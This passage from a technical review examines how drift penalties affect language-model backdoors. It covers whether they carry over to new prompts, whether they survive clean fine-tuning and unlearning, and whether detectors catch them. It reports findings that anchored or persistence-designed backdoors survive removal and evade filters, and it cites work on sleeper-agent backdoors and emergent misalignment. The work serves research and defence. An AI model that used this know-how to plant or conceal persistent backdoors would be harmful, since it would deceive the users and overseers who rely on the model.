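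A further experiment varied the words in the poisoned data but kept the users' own label words the same. With five common words the attackers chose by hand, the ASR was about 99% on both sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) but 70% on tweets. With 25 words found by a program instead, it was 100% on SST-2, 68% on IMDB and 96% on tweets. With both lists together, it was at least 99.9% on all three. The broader set of words made the backdoor more dependable, but the lists differed in both length and kind, so it's unclear how much the number of words mattered on its own.

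Mei and colleagues also tested which weights the backdoor depends on. Freezing the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) lowered the ASR by at most 0.4 points, while freezing the layers above them cut it to between 14% and 35%. A drift penalty that treats all weights alike would constrain these layers as strongly as the embeddings, even though the backdoor depends much more on the layers.

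These results, which include changes to the prompts themselves, make it hard to argue that a backdoor needs a drift penalty to carry over to new prompts. But the users' retraining makes the task easier in one respect, because it usually involves thousands of clean examples that teach the model what words to produce under the new prompt. The backdoor then only has to push the answer towards the right meaning. Kandpal and colleagues' models have to learn what words to produce from the prompt alone. Mei and colleagues didn't try their method in that setting, or test whether a drift penalty would help when the poisoned data contained fewer label words.

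## Why plain cross-entropy may tie a backdoor to its training prompt

In their 2023 ablation, Kandpal and colleagues report that backdoors trained with plain cross-entropy carried over worse to held-out prompts, but they don't test why. They compare the three losses by ASR alone, so several different causes could explain the result. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning offer some clues, because they examine in detail how a model trained on one kind of prompt behaves under others.

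### A model that answers trivia questions with "True"

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a task in which the model must answer "True" if the first of two sentences implies the second and "False" if it doesn't. During training they also asked the model trivia questions, each after one solved example. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to these questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, so were more than 99% of its answers to requests for a German translation.

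Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation, meaning that the model answers in its training format regardless of the prompt. It did so even though the solved example showed what kind of answer was needed. The backdoor tests may have the same problem, because they rely on solved examples to show the model its new label words.

The table shows scores with one solved example, before and after fine-tuning on RTE. The last column gives the scores for a remedy that Wang and colleagues propose.

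| Test | Before | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (does one text imply another?), % | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?), % | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA, exact match, % | 17.6 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
| Web questions, exact match, % | 9.7 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| News summaries, overlap with reference | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

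Standard fine-tuning preserved performance only on CB and WiC, which have the same answer format as RTE. WiC performance was at chance before fine-tuning and could not drop meaningfully, so the evidence that the model kept, and even improved, its ability on tasks in that format comes from CB.

To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels at random. The labels are still "True" or "False", but the sentences no longer predict which, so the gradient on the shuffled data mainly teaches the format. They measured the cosine similarity between this gradient and the gradient for the correct labels on the same inputs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was about 1 at step 0 and had dropped to about 0.2 by step 400, when almost all the model's answers were "True" or "False".

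A small calculation shows why the two gradients start out alike. Suppose the model at first gives "True" and "False" a probability of 1% each, and all other words together 98%. Cross-entropy pushes the correct word's score up by one minus its probability, and every other word's score down by that word's probability. An example labelled "True" therefore pushes "True" up by 0.99 and "False" down by 0.01. If half the examples have each label, the average push is 0.49 upwards for both words, and shuffling the labels doesn't change it. Once each word has a probability of 50%, the pushes are 0.5 up and 0.5 down, which cancel on average, so the only thing left to learn is which sentences go with which answer.

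The two-stage remedy separates learning the format from learning the task. The first stage freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input, which learns much of the format. The second stage freezes the soft prompt and trains the model. Users then remove the soft prompt for tasks in other formats. The resulting model scored 92.8% on RTE, slightly more than the 92.1% from standard fine-tuning, and kept its trivia score, so it could learn the task without forgetting how to answer other questions. Its translation score still fell by half, so format learning wasn't the only cause of damage.

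The trivia score still fell to 0.03% even when every RTE training input came after a solved example. More varied training data helped, and the score was 15.8% when Wang and colleagues mixed RTE with English–French translation and used no soft prompt.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Format specialisation could explain why a backdoor fails under a new prompt, but three other effects could also explain it. The model might have tied the trigger to the surrounding template, or to the particular label word it had to produce. Plain cross-entropy might instead have moved the weights too far and damaged many abilities at once. These explanations predict different results on held-out prompts.

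| Explanation | Clean accuracy | ASR | Would stopping early or a lower learning rate work as well as a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format specialisation | falls | falls too | stopping early probably wouldn't, because the model learns the format first |
| Trigger bound to the template | holds | falls in a new format, even with the old label words | no clear prediction |
| Trigger bound to the label word | holds | falls more with new label words than with new formats | no clear prediction |
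| Too much movement in general | may fall | falls as the weights move further | yes |

More than one of these explanations may be true. For example, a long training run could bind the trigger more and more tightly to its label word, and stopping early would then help by limiting this.

### Format specialisation

The effect was very strong in mT5, but it may have been weaker in the 2023 experiments. One reason is that the loss may have been different. When softmax covers the whole vocabulary, training pushes up both "True" and "False" at the expense of all other words. If softmax covers only the two label words, every push up on one is matched by an equal push down on the other, so the loss doesn't favour the pair over the rest of the vocabulary. Kandpal and colleagues' formula can be read either way. If their softmax covered only the label words, their plain cross-entropy lacked the main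 cause of format specialisation in mT5.

The scoring also hides the most basic form of the problem, where the model answers with a label the prompt didn't call for. When the prompt calls for "bad" or "good", a model that is most likely to write "Negative" still gets full marks if it ranks "bad" above "good" for bad reviews. Translation doesn't hide such errors, because the model must generate the whole answer.

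Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, found the same asymmetry in ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo, a model with 1 billion weights. Training on a classification task lowered scores on tasks that require writing by an average of 61.4%, while training on a writing task changed classification scores by only 0.3%. They point out that they scored classification by comparing the labels' logits, which made it easier for the models to keep their classification scores.

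Sun and Dredze also tested fine-tuned models in three formats: the training format, a bare input and output, and a readable instruction. Checkpoints from early in pretraining depended heavily on the training format. Later checkpoints and Llama 3 8B did about as well with the instruction as with the training format. A recent model with much more pretraining may therefore be less prone to this problem than the models in the 2023 ablation.

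Results from the backdoored models give mixed support for format specialisation. It fits the link between ASR and clean accuracy across sentiment prompts. But it can't explain why the 2.7-billion-parameter model with the encyclopedia backdoor classified clean entries well under its held-out prompt while the backdoor mostly failed.

It is also unclear why a penalty on weight distance would prevent format specialisation. Such a penalty mostly allows the changes that reduce the loss most for the distance they move the weights, and early in mT5's training those changes taught it the format. A penalty strong enough to prevent them might well have prevented the backdoor too. Format specialisation probably accounts for some of the damage to translation, but it is a weak explanation for the ablation result.

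### A trigger bound to its template

The encyclopedia backdoor in the 2.7-billion-parameter model looks more like one whose trigger works only in its training template. The trigger never appears outside that template in the poisoned data, so the data can't show whether the template matters.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They put a white patch on images of 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The network then read almost every patched 0 to 4 as a 7, but only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s.

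Adding clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised the 9.8% to 60.5%, and the network still classified at most 0.3% of unpatched digits as 7s. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the rate to 6.2%, and every run had the same number of training steps, so neither more data nor longer training explains the gain. Without the clean 0s to 4s, a digit's shape predicted the label 7 as well as the patch did, and adding them removed that ambiguity. The two backdoors would have looked the same in a test on only patched 0s to 4s, just as all three losses in the 2023 ablation looked equally good under the poisoning prompt.

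The same effect occurs in language models. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, had it write lists of numbers for a user with a particular name, and fine-tuned another copy on those lists. The lists contained no German words, and the second copy never answered that user in German. When they mixed in twenty times as many ordinary lists for other users, the second copy answered the named user in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. Training on the original lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data, since the effect disappeared when they replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions.

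They explain this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger occurs in a new kind of prompt is

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent a penalty on drift from the original model. The penalty acts like extra examples without the planted behaviour, of which a contain only the task and c contain only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a. The task fills most of the input and the trigger only a little, so tying the behaviour to the task takes a smaller change in the weights than tying it to the trigger.

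With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000, L is only 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, near the measured 72%, while adding unrelated clean examples (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

The formula also predicts how a drift penalty affects L, and this prediction counts against the 2023 result. Doubling the penalty doubles both a and c, which lowers the 76% to 61%. A stronger penalty never raises L, whatever the other quantities are, because it always favours crediting the larger feature, the task. Clarke and colleagues call the model a simplified hypothesis, and it leaves out the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Still, it shows that a drift penalty can make a language model less likely to credit the trigger.

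Kandpal and colleagues' poisoned data already contained clean examples in the same template, so the template alone couldn't predict the target class. The data showed that the trigger mattered in that template but gave no evidence that it should matter elsewhere, and adding more clean examples in the same template wouldn't have changed that.

The trigger a model learns can also vary in ways that are hard to predict. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied adapters, small sets of added weights that people share for use with a public model. Lelle used ordinary fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in a malicious-prompt detector, with a citation of a technical standard as the trigger. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, other citations from the same series triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but citations with the same structure from other series did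 so only 17% of the time. The backdoor therefore depended on a particular token rather than the general form of a citation.

In a small Llama model trained the same way, the backdoor depended on a different part of the phrase, an ordinary word at its beginning. Any added text that started with that word triggered the backdoor about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other text. Lelle kept the template and the answer words fixed, so these tests don't show whether the backdoor also depended on them. But the results make it risky to assume that plain cross-entropy ties backdoors to the same features in every model.

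### A trigger bound to its label word

Cross-entropy trains the model to produce "Negative" on triggered reviews, and the poisoned data never uses "bad" as a label. The best direct evidence that this matters comes from *BadEdit*, where changing the label word weakened sentiment backdoors far more than changing the prompt format did. However, those backdoors were made by model editing rather than fine-tuning.

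A drift penalty could help a backdoor work with new label words if the smallest change that raises the score of "Negative" acts through a representation that "Negative" and "bad" share. Suppose training must raise the score of "Negative" by 4 on triggered reviews. It can strengthen a link from the trigger to a general representation of negative sentiment, which raises the scores of both words, or a direct link from the trigger to "Negative", which doesn't change the score of "bad". Let u be the change in the shared link and v the change in the direct one.

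| | Strong shared link: 3u + v = 4 | Weak shared link: u/3 + v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest move | u = 1.2, v = 0.4; "bad" rises by 3.6 | u = 1.2, v = 3.6; "bad" rises by 0.4 |
| Equal changes in both links | u = 1, v = 1; "bad" rises by 3 | u = 3, v = 3; "bad" rises by 1 |

A weak drift penalty leads to the shortest move that fits the data. In this example, plain gradient descent finds the same move without a penalty, because each step changes the two links in proportion to their effect on "Negative". But most language models are trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the steps so that weights change by more similar amounts. If the two links change equally, adding a penalty raises the effect on "bad" from 3 to 3.6 when the shared link is strong, and lowers it from 1 to 0.4 when the shared link is weak.

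The drift penalty can tie the backdoor more or less closely to the label word, depending on how the pretrained model represents sentiment. It would tend to loosen the tie in models that already represent "Negative", "bad" and "no" as expressions of one idea. That might have helped GPT-J's backdoor work on all twelve prompts.

The optimiser seems to affect which feature a behaviour attaches to. Clarke and colleagues found that their German backdoor never appeared when they trained another model, Gemma 3, with plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive optimiser. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on obsolete bird names, which made it answer general questions in a nineteenth-century style when the prompt contained one user's name. With plain gradient descent, the model still learned the style, but no longer used it only when that name was present. An explanation of the 2023 ablation that considers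 only the loss may therefore be incomplete.

### Too much movement in general

If plain cross-entropy simply moved the weights further than the backdoor required, smaller or fewer steps might do as well as a penalty.

There is good evidence that smaller steps reduce ordinary forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models with only 6 million weights, pretrained on English and then fine-tuned until they all reached the same loss on Spanish. A lower learning rate preserved more English, even though the models had learned Spanish equally well by that measure. The benefit levelled off as the rate fell. With a penalty on changes to the model's predictions for earlier data, even a high learning rate caused little forgetting, so a penalty and a low learning rate can partly replace each other.

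*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives a reason to take the smallest steps early in training. It bounds the forgetting in a single step by a quantity proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, its square root halves, so the learning rate can double without raising the bound. The paper therefore proposes starting with a low learning rate and raising it as the loss falls. This fits the mT5 results, where most of the harm came in the first few hundred steps.

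*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original models' outputs on the new task predicts forgetting, whatever the training method. In a small image network, runs with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve of forgetting against divergence. If a backdoor's carry-over to new prompts followed a similar rule, a penalised and an unpenalised backdoor with the same divergence would carry over equally well.

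However, a backdoor can keep this divergence small only on inputs without the trigger. Suppose the original model gives the target class a 10% probability on a triggered review and the backdoored model gives it 99%. The divergence on that review is then 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.2.

Stopping early looks less promising than lowering the learning rate. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics and programming and tested them at several points in training. In one model, an instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first test and 11.8 by the end, so stopping at the first test would have avoided little more than a third of the loss. Elcock and colleagues conclude that early stopping is unlikely to prevent such changes fully, because many appear by the time the model has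 learned its task.

Here too, distance predicted behaviour imperfectly. Some scores fell early and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving away from where they began.

In the same study, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model (a KL penalty) reduced the average change across 112 measurements from 4.7 points to 2.3 at its strongest setting. It reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Other results on whether such a penalty can prevent forgetting without also preventing learning conflict:

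- *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a fairly strong KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting at a modest cost in learning. A weaker one cost nothing in learning but let more forgetting through. Combined with replay of other text, the weaker penalty reduced forgetting more than sevenfold.
- *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that weak KL penalties barely reduced forgetting in Qwen3-8B, while stronger ones could hold back learning without restoring the lost abilities.

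The two papers tried overlapping penalty strengths, so strength alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. The model, the task, and the text used to compute the penalty may matter more.

Too much drift from the pretrained model is therefore a plausible cause of the 2023 result, and it should be tested first because the test doesn't require a theory of how the model stores the backdoor. But these studies measure lost abilities, which is not quite the same as a backdoor failing to spread beyond its training prompt.

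### Drift penalties in current models

In the closest recent comparison, plain cross-entropy caused almost the reverse problem by making the backdoor too broad. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice, with a trigger in the system prompt of every example, then asked it general questions on other subjects. Averaged over four kinds of trigger, the model fine-tuned with plain cross-entropy gave misaligned answers 61% of the time with the trigger and 42% without it.

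A KL penalty left the rate with the trigger at 63% and cut the rate without the trigger to 3%. The penalty confined the triggered behaviour to the trigger without affecting its spread to new subjects. It apparently made up for the missing clean examples by holding the model to its original answers under the default prompt. In two related experiments without a backdoor, Zhao and colleagues got much the same result by mixing in the original model's answers under that prompt. Kandpal and colleagues had clean examples from the start, so they had less need of a penalty for this purpose.

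Defenders use KL penalties because they limit how far a behaviour spreads. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad answers in one field makes a model behave badly in others. The table shows the percentage of answers from Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) that were misaligned, first for general questions and then for questions from the training field.

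| Training data | Plain fine-tuning | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |

The penalty almost stopped the spread, but it also weakened the behaviour in the field where the model had learned it. A penalty on changes in the model's internal activations had almost no effect on either, so a penalty's effect depends heavily on what it measures.

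Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on arithmetic with redefined symbols, in which a plus sign, for example, could mean something else. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the three redefined versions, but the score never exceeded 1% with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model was initially weak. It scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty seems to obstruct tasks that contradict strongly learned behavior. Labeling a glowing review negative is such a task, so an attacker who applied a strong KL penalty to triggered inputs could fail to implant the backdoor altogether. Logit anchoring avoids this problem by applying its penalty only to clean inputs.

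Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use an adaptive KL penalty, which is stronger when a separate detector judges a batch of training data harmful and weaker otherwise. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, five models complied with about 97% of harmful requests. A fixed constraint cut this to between 4% and 14%, and the adaptive penalty to between 2% and 9%. This defence would probably let a sentiment backdoor through, because the detector checks for harmful content and a film review with the wrong label contains none.

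A KL penalty does poorly when the aim is to keep one learned trait and suppress another. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared it with three other established methods in nine such experiments. The KL penalty came last overall, even though they chose the best of three strengths for each experiment. They describe it as limiting generalisation indiscriminately.

These results make it seem surprising that a drift penalty would help a backdoor spread, but they concern penalties on outputs, while the 2023 penalty acts on the weights. The difference could matter because, according to a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that Kaczér and colleagues cite, becoming misaligned in general takes smaller weight changes than becoming misaligned in only one field. If a general link from trigger to class also takes a smaller change than a link confined to one template, a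 penalty on weight distance would favour the general link. This is probably the best available argument for the 2023 result, though nobody seems to have measured the two changes for a backdoor.

### The missing control

Neither these studies nor the 2023 ablation compares penalised and unpenalised backdoors at equal weight distance. Such a test should include unpenalised runs with lower learning rates. It would also help to compare runs with equal divergence on clean inputs, and runs that fit the poisoned data equally well. Without these controls, a penalised backdoor might carry over better only because its training stopped at a different stage.

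To distinguish the other three explanations, an experiment would need to measure both clean accuracy and ASR for each loss, using some prompts that change only the format and others that change only the label words.

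## Whether staying close makes a backdoor harder to remove

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, which may erase a backdoor. A drift penalty might make the backdoor easier or harder to erase. A small change might undo a backdoor that is close to the pretrained weights, but such a backdoor might also disturb the model so little that further training has nothing to correct. Published experiments seem to support both possibilities.

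### Removal with ordinary text

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights on ordinary text, using the language modelling loss. They report that 500 steps were enough to remove the backdoor, no matter how long the attacker had trained the model to plant it. Pretraining such a model takes about 400,000 steps.

The result did depend on the text.

| Model | ASR, % | Clean accuracy, % |
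|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 83 |
| Backdoored | 97 | 93 |
| After BooksCorpus (e-books) | 6 | 87 |
| After OpenWebText (web pages) | 13 | 86 |
| After Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 37 | 73 |

Training on books brought the ASR back to the original model's level, and training on web pages came close. Clean accuracy stayed above the original's in both cases, so the model kept some of what it had learned from the attacker's fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles left the ASR at 37% and accuracy ten points below the original's. Some of that 37% may be ordinary error. If the task was sentiment classification with evenly split classes, a model with 73% accuracy could misclassify up to 54% of positive reviews as negative without any trigger.

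Kandpal and colleagues point out that books and Wikipedia would be harder for attackers to poison than web pages. That is a sensible reason to prefer them, but Wikipedia gave defenders the worst result of the three.

Their experiment shows that a backdoor planted with a drift penalty can be fragile. But they didn't try to remove one planted with plain cross-entropy, so we can't tell whether the penalty made the backdoor more or less fragile.

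### Anchored backdoors that outlasted clean training

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues included a control without a penalty. They backdoored three CIFAR-10 image classifiers: one trained from random weights on the poisoned data, one trained from a clean model with plain fine-tuning, and one trained from the same clean model with logit anchoring. They then fine-tuned each classifier for 400 steps on 2,000 clean images.

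This removed the backdoor from the classifier trained from random weights. It weakened the backdoor added by plain fine-tuning and failed to remove the one added by anchored fine-tuning. So starting from a clean model was enough to make a backdoor harder to remove, and anchoring made it harder still. The comparison didn't include a model with an L2 penalty.

Distance between weights probably doesn't explain the advantage of anchoring, because the weights of anchored models didn't consistently end up closer to the clean model's than those of unanchored ones. Only their outputs on clean images were reliably closer, so if closeness matters here, closeness in behaviour is more likely to be the reason.

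A second defence, neural attention distillation, fine-tunes the suspect model using a clean model as a guide. With the same 2,000 images, it almost completely removed the backdoor from both models that had started from the clean classifier, including the anchored one. But the guide was another clean network of the same size, trained for the same task, so a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model.

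Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for anchoring in language models. They continued training the backdoored sentiment and news models on each task's full clean training set. For the two free-text backdoors, which made the model name a wrong mother tongue or give negative opinions, they used clean instruction data instead. The table gives the ASR after this training and, in brackets, the share of the earlier zero-shot ASR that remained.

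| Model | Target task | Plain fine-tuning, % | Logit anchoring, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Sentiment | 22 (30) | 29 (54) |
| GPT-2 XL | News topics | 3 (11) | 35 (41) |
| GPT-2 XL | Mother tongue | 0 (0) | 51 (55) |
| GPT-2 XL | Negative opinions | 14 (15) | 19 (22) |
| GPT-J | Sentiment | 0 (0) | 44 (48) |
| GPT-J | News topics | 0 (no backdoor at the start) | 18 (21) |
| GPT-J | Mother tongue | 0 (0) | 38 (42) |
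| GPT-J | Negative opinions | 11 (12) | 14 (14) |

The anchored backdoor ended with the higher ASR in every row. The GPT-J news result is weak evidence about removal, since plain fine-tuning had never planted a working backdoor there. The differences for negative opinions are small, and clean models scored 8% and 4% on that measure after the same training. In the other five rows, anchoring clearly helped the backdoor survive, although clean training still removed nearly half of it or more.

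The control is weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues tested removal only on the backdoors made from 15 examples, where plain fine-tuning had worked erratically even before removal. A backdoor planted by plain fine-tuning on the full training set might have lasted longer.

Two other methods in their comparison suggest that the number of changed weights doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor survives clean training. Fine-tuning only the first few layers left at least nine-tenths of the weights untouched, yet the ASR on sentiment and news fell to 5% or less after clean training. Model editing also changed few weights, but its backdoors kept an ASR between 85% and 100% on the same tasks. The edited models had barely changed their answers to clean inputs, which again suggests that staying close in behaviour helps a backdoor survive. But editing differs from fine-tuning in many other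 ways, so this is only a hint.

### Why the results differ

The experiments have little in common beyond the question.

| | GPT-Neo | Image classifier | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | distance between weights | change in logits on clean images | change in logits on clean text |
| Clean data for removal | ordinary text | images from the target task | target task or instructions |
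| Length of removal | 500 steps | 400 steps | for sentiment, about 6,300 and 3,200 steps |
| Control without a penalty | no | yes | yes |
| Penalised backdoor afterwards | gone or nearly gone with two of three texts | still present | weakened |

The length of removal training probably isn't the main cause. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were trained for roughly six to twelve times as many steps as GPT-Neo, and part of their anchored sentiment backdoors still remained, though the amount of text in each step may have differed.

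The choice of clean data is a more likely explanation. When the loss on the defender's data is already low, the gradient is small and fine-tuning hardly changes the weights. The anchored image classifier still sorted clean images about as well as the original, so further training on clean images had little to correct. A language model fine-tuned on film reviews has more to relearn from ordinary text, and this could disturb the backdoor. If so, a defender should train on varied text even if the model is only needed to classify sentiment.

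This account fits GPT-2 XL and GPT-J less well. Their zero-shot accuracy on clean reviews was low even with anchoring, so they still had a lot to learn from the clean training set, yet the backdoor partly survived. Perhaps anchoring had produced a stronger backdoor from the 15 examples.

The kind of penalty may matter as much as the data. If closeness in behaviour protects a backdoor, the penalty on weight distance in the 2023 experiments would offer little protection, because it doesn't reliably keep answers to clean inputs unchanged. That would be consistent with the quick removal, but a plain backdoor in the same GPT-Neo model might have been removed just as quickly. Settling this would require planting plain, distance-penalised and anchored backdoors in copies of one language model, then training each on both kinds of clean data.

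### Persistence in newer models

Recent work gives defenders less reason to rely on clean fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested backdoored sentiment models over two rounds of fine-tuning, first on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in. Each cell shows the ASR at release, after the first round and after the second.

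| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning | 100 → 70 → under 30 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Variant based on cross-entropy | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Model editing | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| Method designed to persist | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

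Plain backdoors mostly faded, but the method designed for persistence lost at most one point. None of the attacks in the table used a drift penalty, so an attacker evidently doesn't need one to make a backdoor last.

In the middle column, the cross-entropy variant's ASR was only 4% after training on the clean reviews but rose to 17% after training on code and mathematics, so a defender who declared the model clean after the first round would have been wrong.

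Efforts to prevent forgetting can also protect the backdoor. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the second round without reviews reduced the most persistent backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) to 67% and sentiment accuracy to 81%. Mixing in clean reviews kept accuracy at 88% but left the ASR at 100%. Freezing some of the weights gave 95% accuracy and also left the ASR at 100%. Users who add their own drift penalty while adapting a downloaded model may run a similar risk, since the penalty would hold the model close to weights that already contain the backdoor.

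In *MetaBackdoor*, a model backdoored to reveal its system prompt still did so in about 40% of triggered cases after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so an ordinary performance check would not have detected the backdoor.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors for writing vulnerable code stayed active through this kind of safety training.

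In all these removal experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack success rate before and after. Someone who downloads a suspicious model can run 500 steps of training on it, but without knowing the trigger, they can't check whether the training removed the backdoor.

### Unlearning a trigger nobody has found

A newer approach tries to get around this. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They planned to give each model eight backdoors, which changed the text's language, mood or capitalisation, or made the model write a fixed sentence.

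To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the normal continuation. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. In the larger Llama model, unlearning the switch to German or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the switch to French. The fixed-sentence backdoors stayed almost fully active when other kinds were removed.

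As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained on the same kind of text without any triggers, and the attack success rates didn't change. This run lasted only 20 steps, but its large batches contained about 84 million tokens in total. Training on ordinary text therefore doesn't erase every backdoor as readily as it did in GPT-Neo. The models, the attacks and the amount of text all differ, so the missing drift penalty is only one of several possible reasons for the different results.

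They also looked at why removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others. For each component of the model, they measured how much a removal shifted its activations (the values it computes) on text with a given trigger. A removal tended to suppress another backdoor when its pattern of shifts resembled the pattern from removing that backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the difference in the two patterns and the other backdoor's remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93 in the larger Llama model and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

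The measure helps explain the results, but defenders can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires the trigger. Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders could instead plant a harmless backdoor and then unlearn it, in the hope that an attacker's backdoor disappears with it. The Gaperon models, which acquired language-switching backdoors during pretraining, offer some support. The researchers later added a capitalisation backdoor, and unlearning it weakened the language-switching ones.

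However, all the triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that general pattern. An attacker's trigger could look quite different. The experiments also didn't include a backdoor planted with a drift penalty. Such a penalty might leave the backdoor in components that other behaviours share, where unlearning could affect it more easily, or in components that other removals hardly change.

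### Defenders who can only send prompts

Users of a paid interface can't fine-tune the model or inspect its weights. Kandpal and colleagues found no practical defence that these users could build into their prompts. Correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger weaken the backdoor, but users who knew the trigger could delete it from their inputs. Choosing the most accurate prompt doesn't help, because it tends to favour the backdoor.

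Users can also filter their inputs with a tool called ONION, which deletes words that make a text less predictable and may therefore catch a strange inserted word. *MetaBackdoor* tested it on a backdoor whose trigger isn't an added word. At the strictest setting, ONION deleted about a tenth of each input and lowered the ASR only from 100% to 90.5%. A drift penalty wouldn't affect this kind of filter, which examines only the text.

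### Detection and comparison with the base model

A defender who can't be sure of removing a backdoor may still want to know whether a model has one. Someone who downloads a finished model can't look for poisoned examples in the training data, because the attacker keeps them.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tried two tests on their image classifiers. One feeds the model random noise and counts how often it gives a single class more than 95% probability, since backdoored models tend to be overconfident on noise. It easily detected the classifier trained from random weights but failed to detect the two fine-tuned from a clean model, one with anchoring and one without, so anchoring wasn't needed to evade this test.

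The other test searches for one small change that pushes many different images into the target class. Again, the model trained from random weights was the easiest to detect, and the anchored model was harder to detect than the plain one. As with removal, the study reports no such test for a model trained with a penalty on weight distance.

Other detectors look for triggered inputs while the model is in use. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* applied one that examines activations, and it flagged 99% of triggered inputs and 10% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand contained the trigger, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector would catch 99 of the 100 triggered ones and raise 9,990 false alarms. Only about 1% of its warnings would be correct. It could still help select inputs for other checks, but it would be a poor basis for blocking them.

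A defender who knows which public model the attacker started from can compare the suspect model with it directly. Bouger and colleagues describe research on model diffing, which compares the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Researchers have applied it to models with hidden triggered behaviour, and Minder and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow task leaves readable traces in the activation differences.

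A drift penalty would affect such comparisons in different ways, depending on what they measure:

- Total weight distance would shrink under an L2 penalty, so a detector that raises an alarm above some threshold would be more likely to miss the backdoor. But distance is weak evidence anyway, because harmless fine-tuning moves the weights too.
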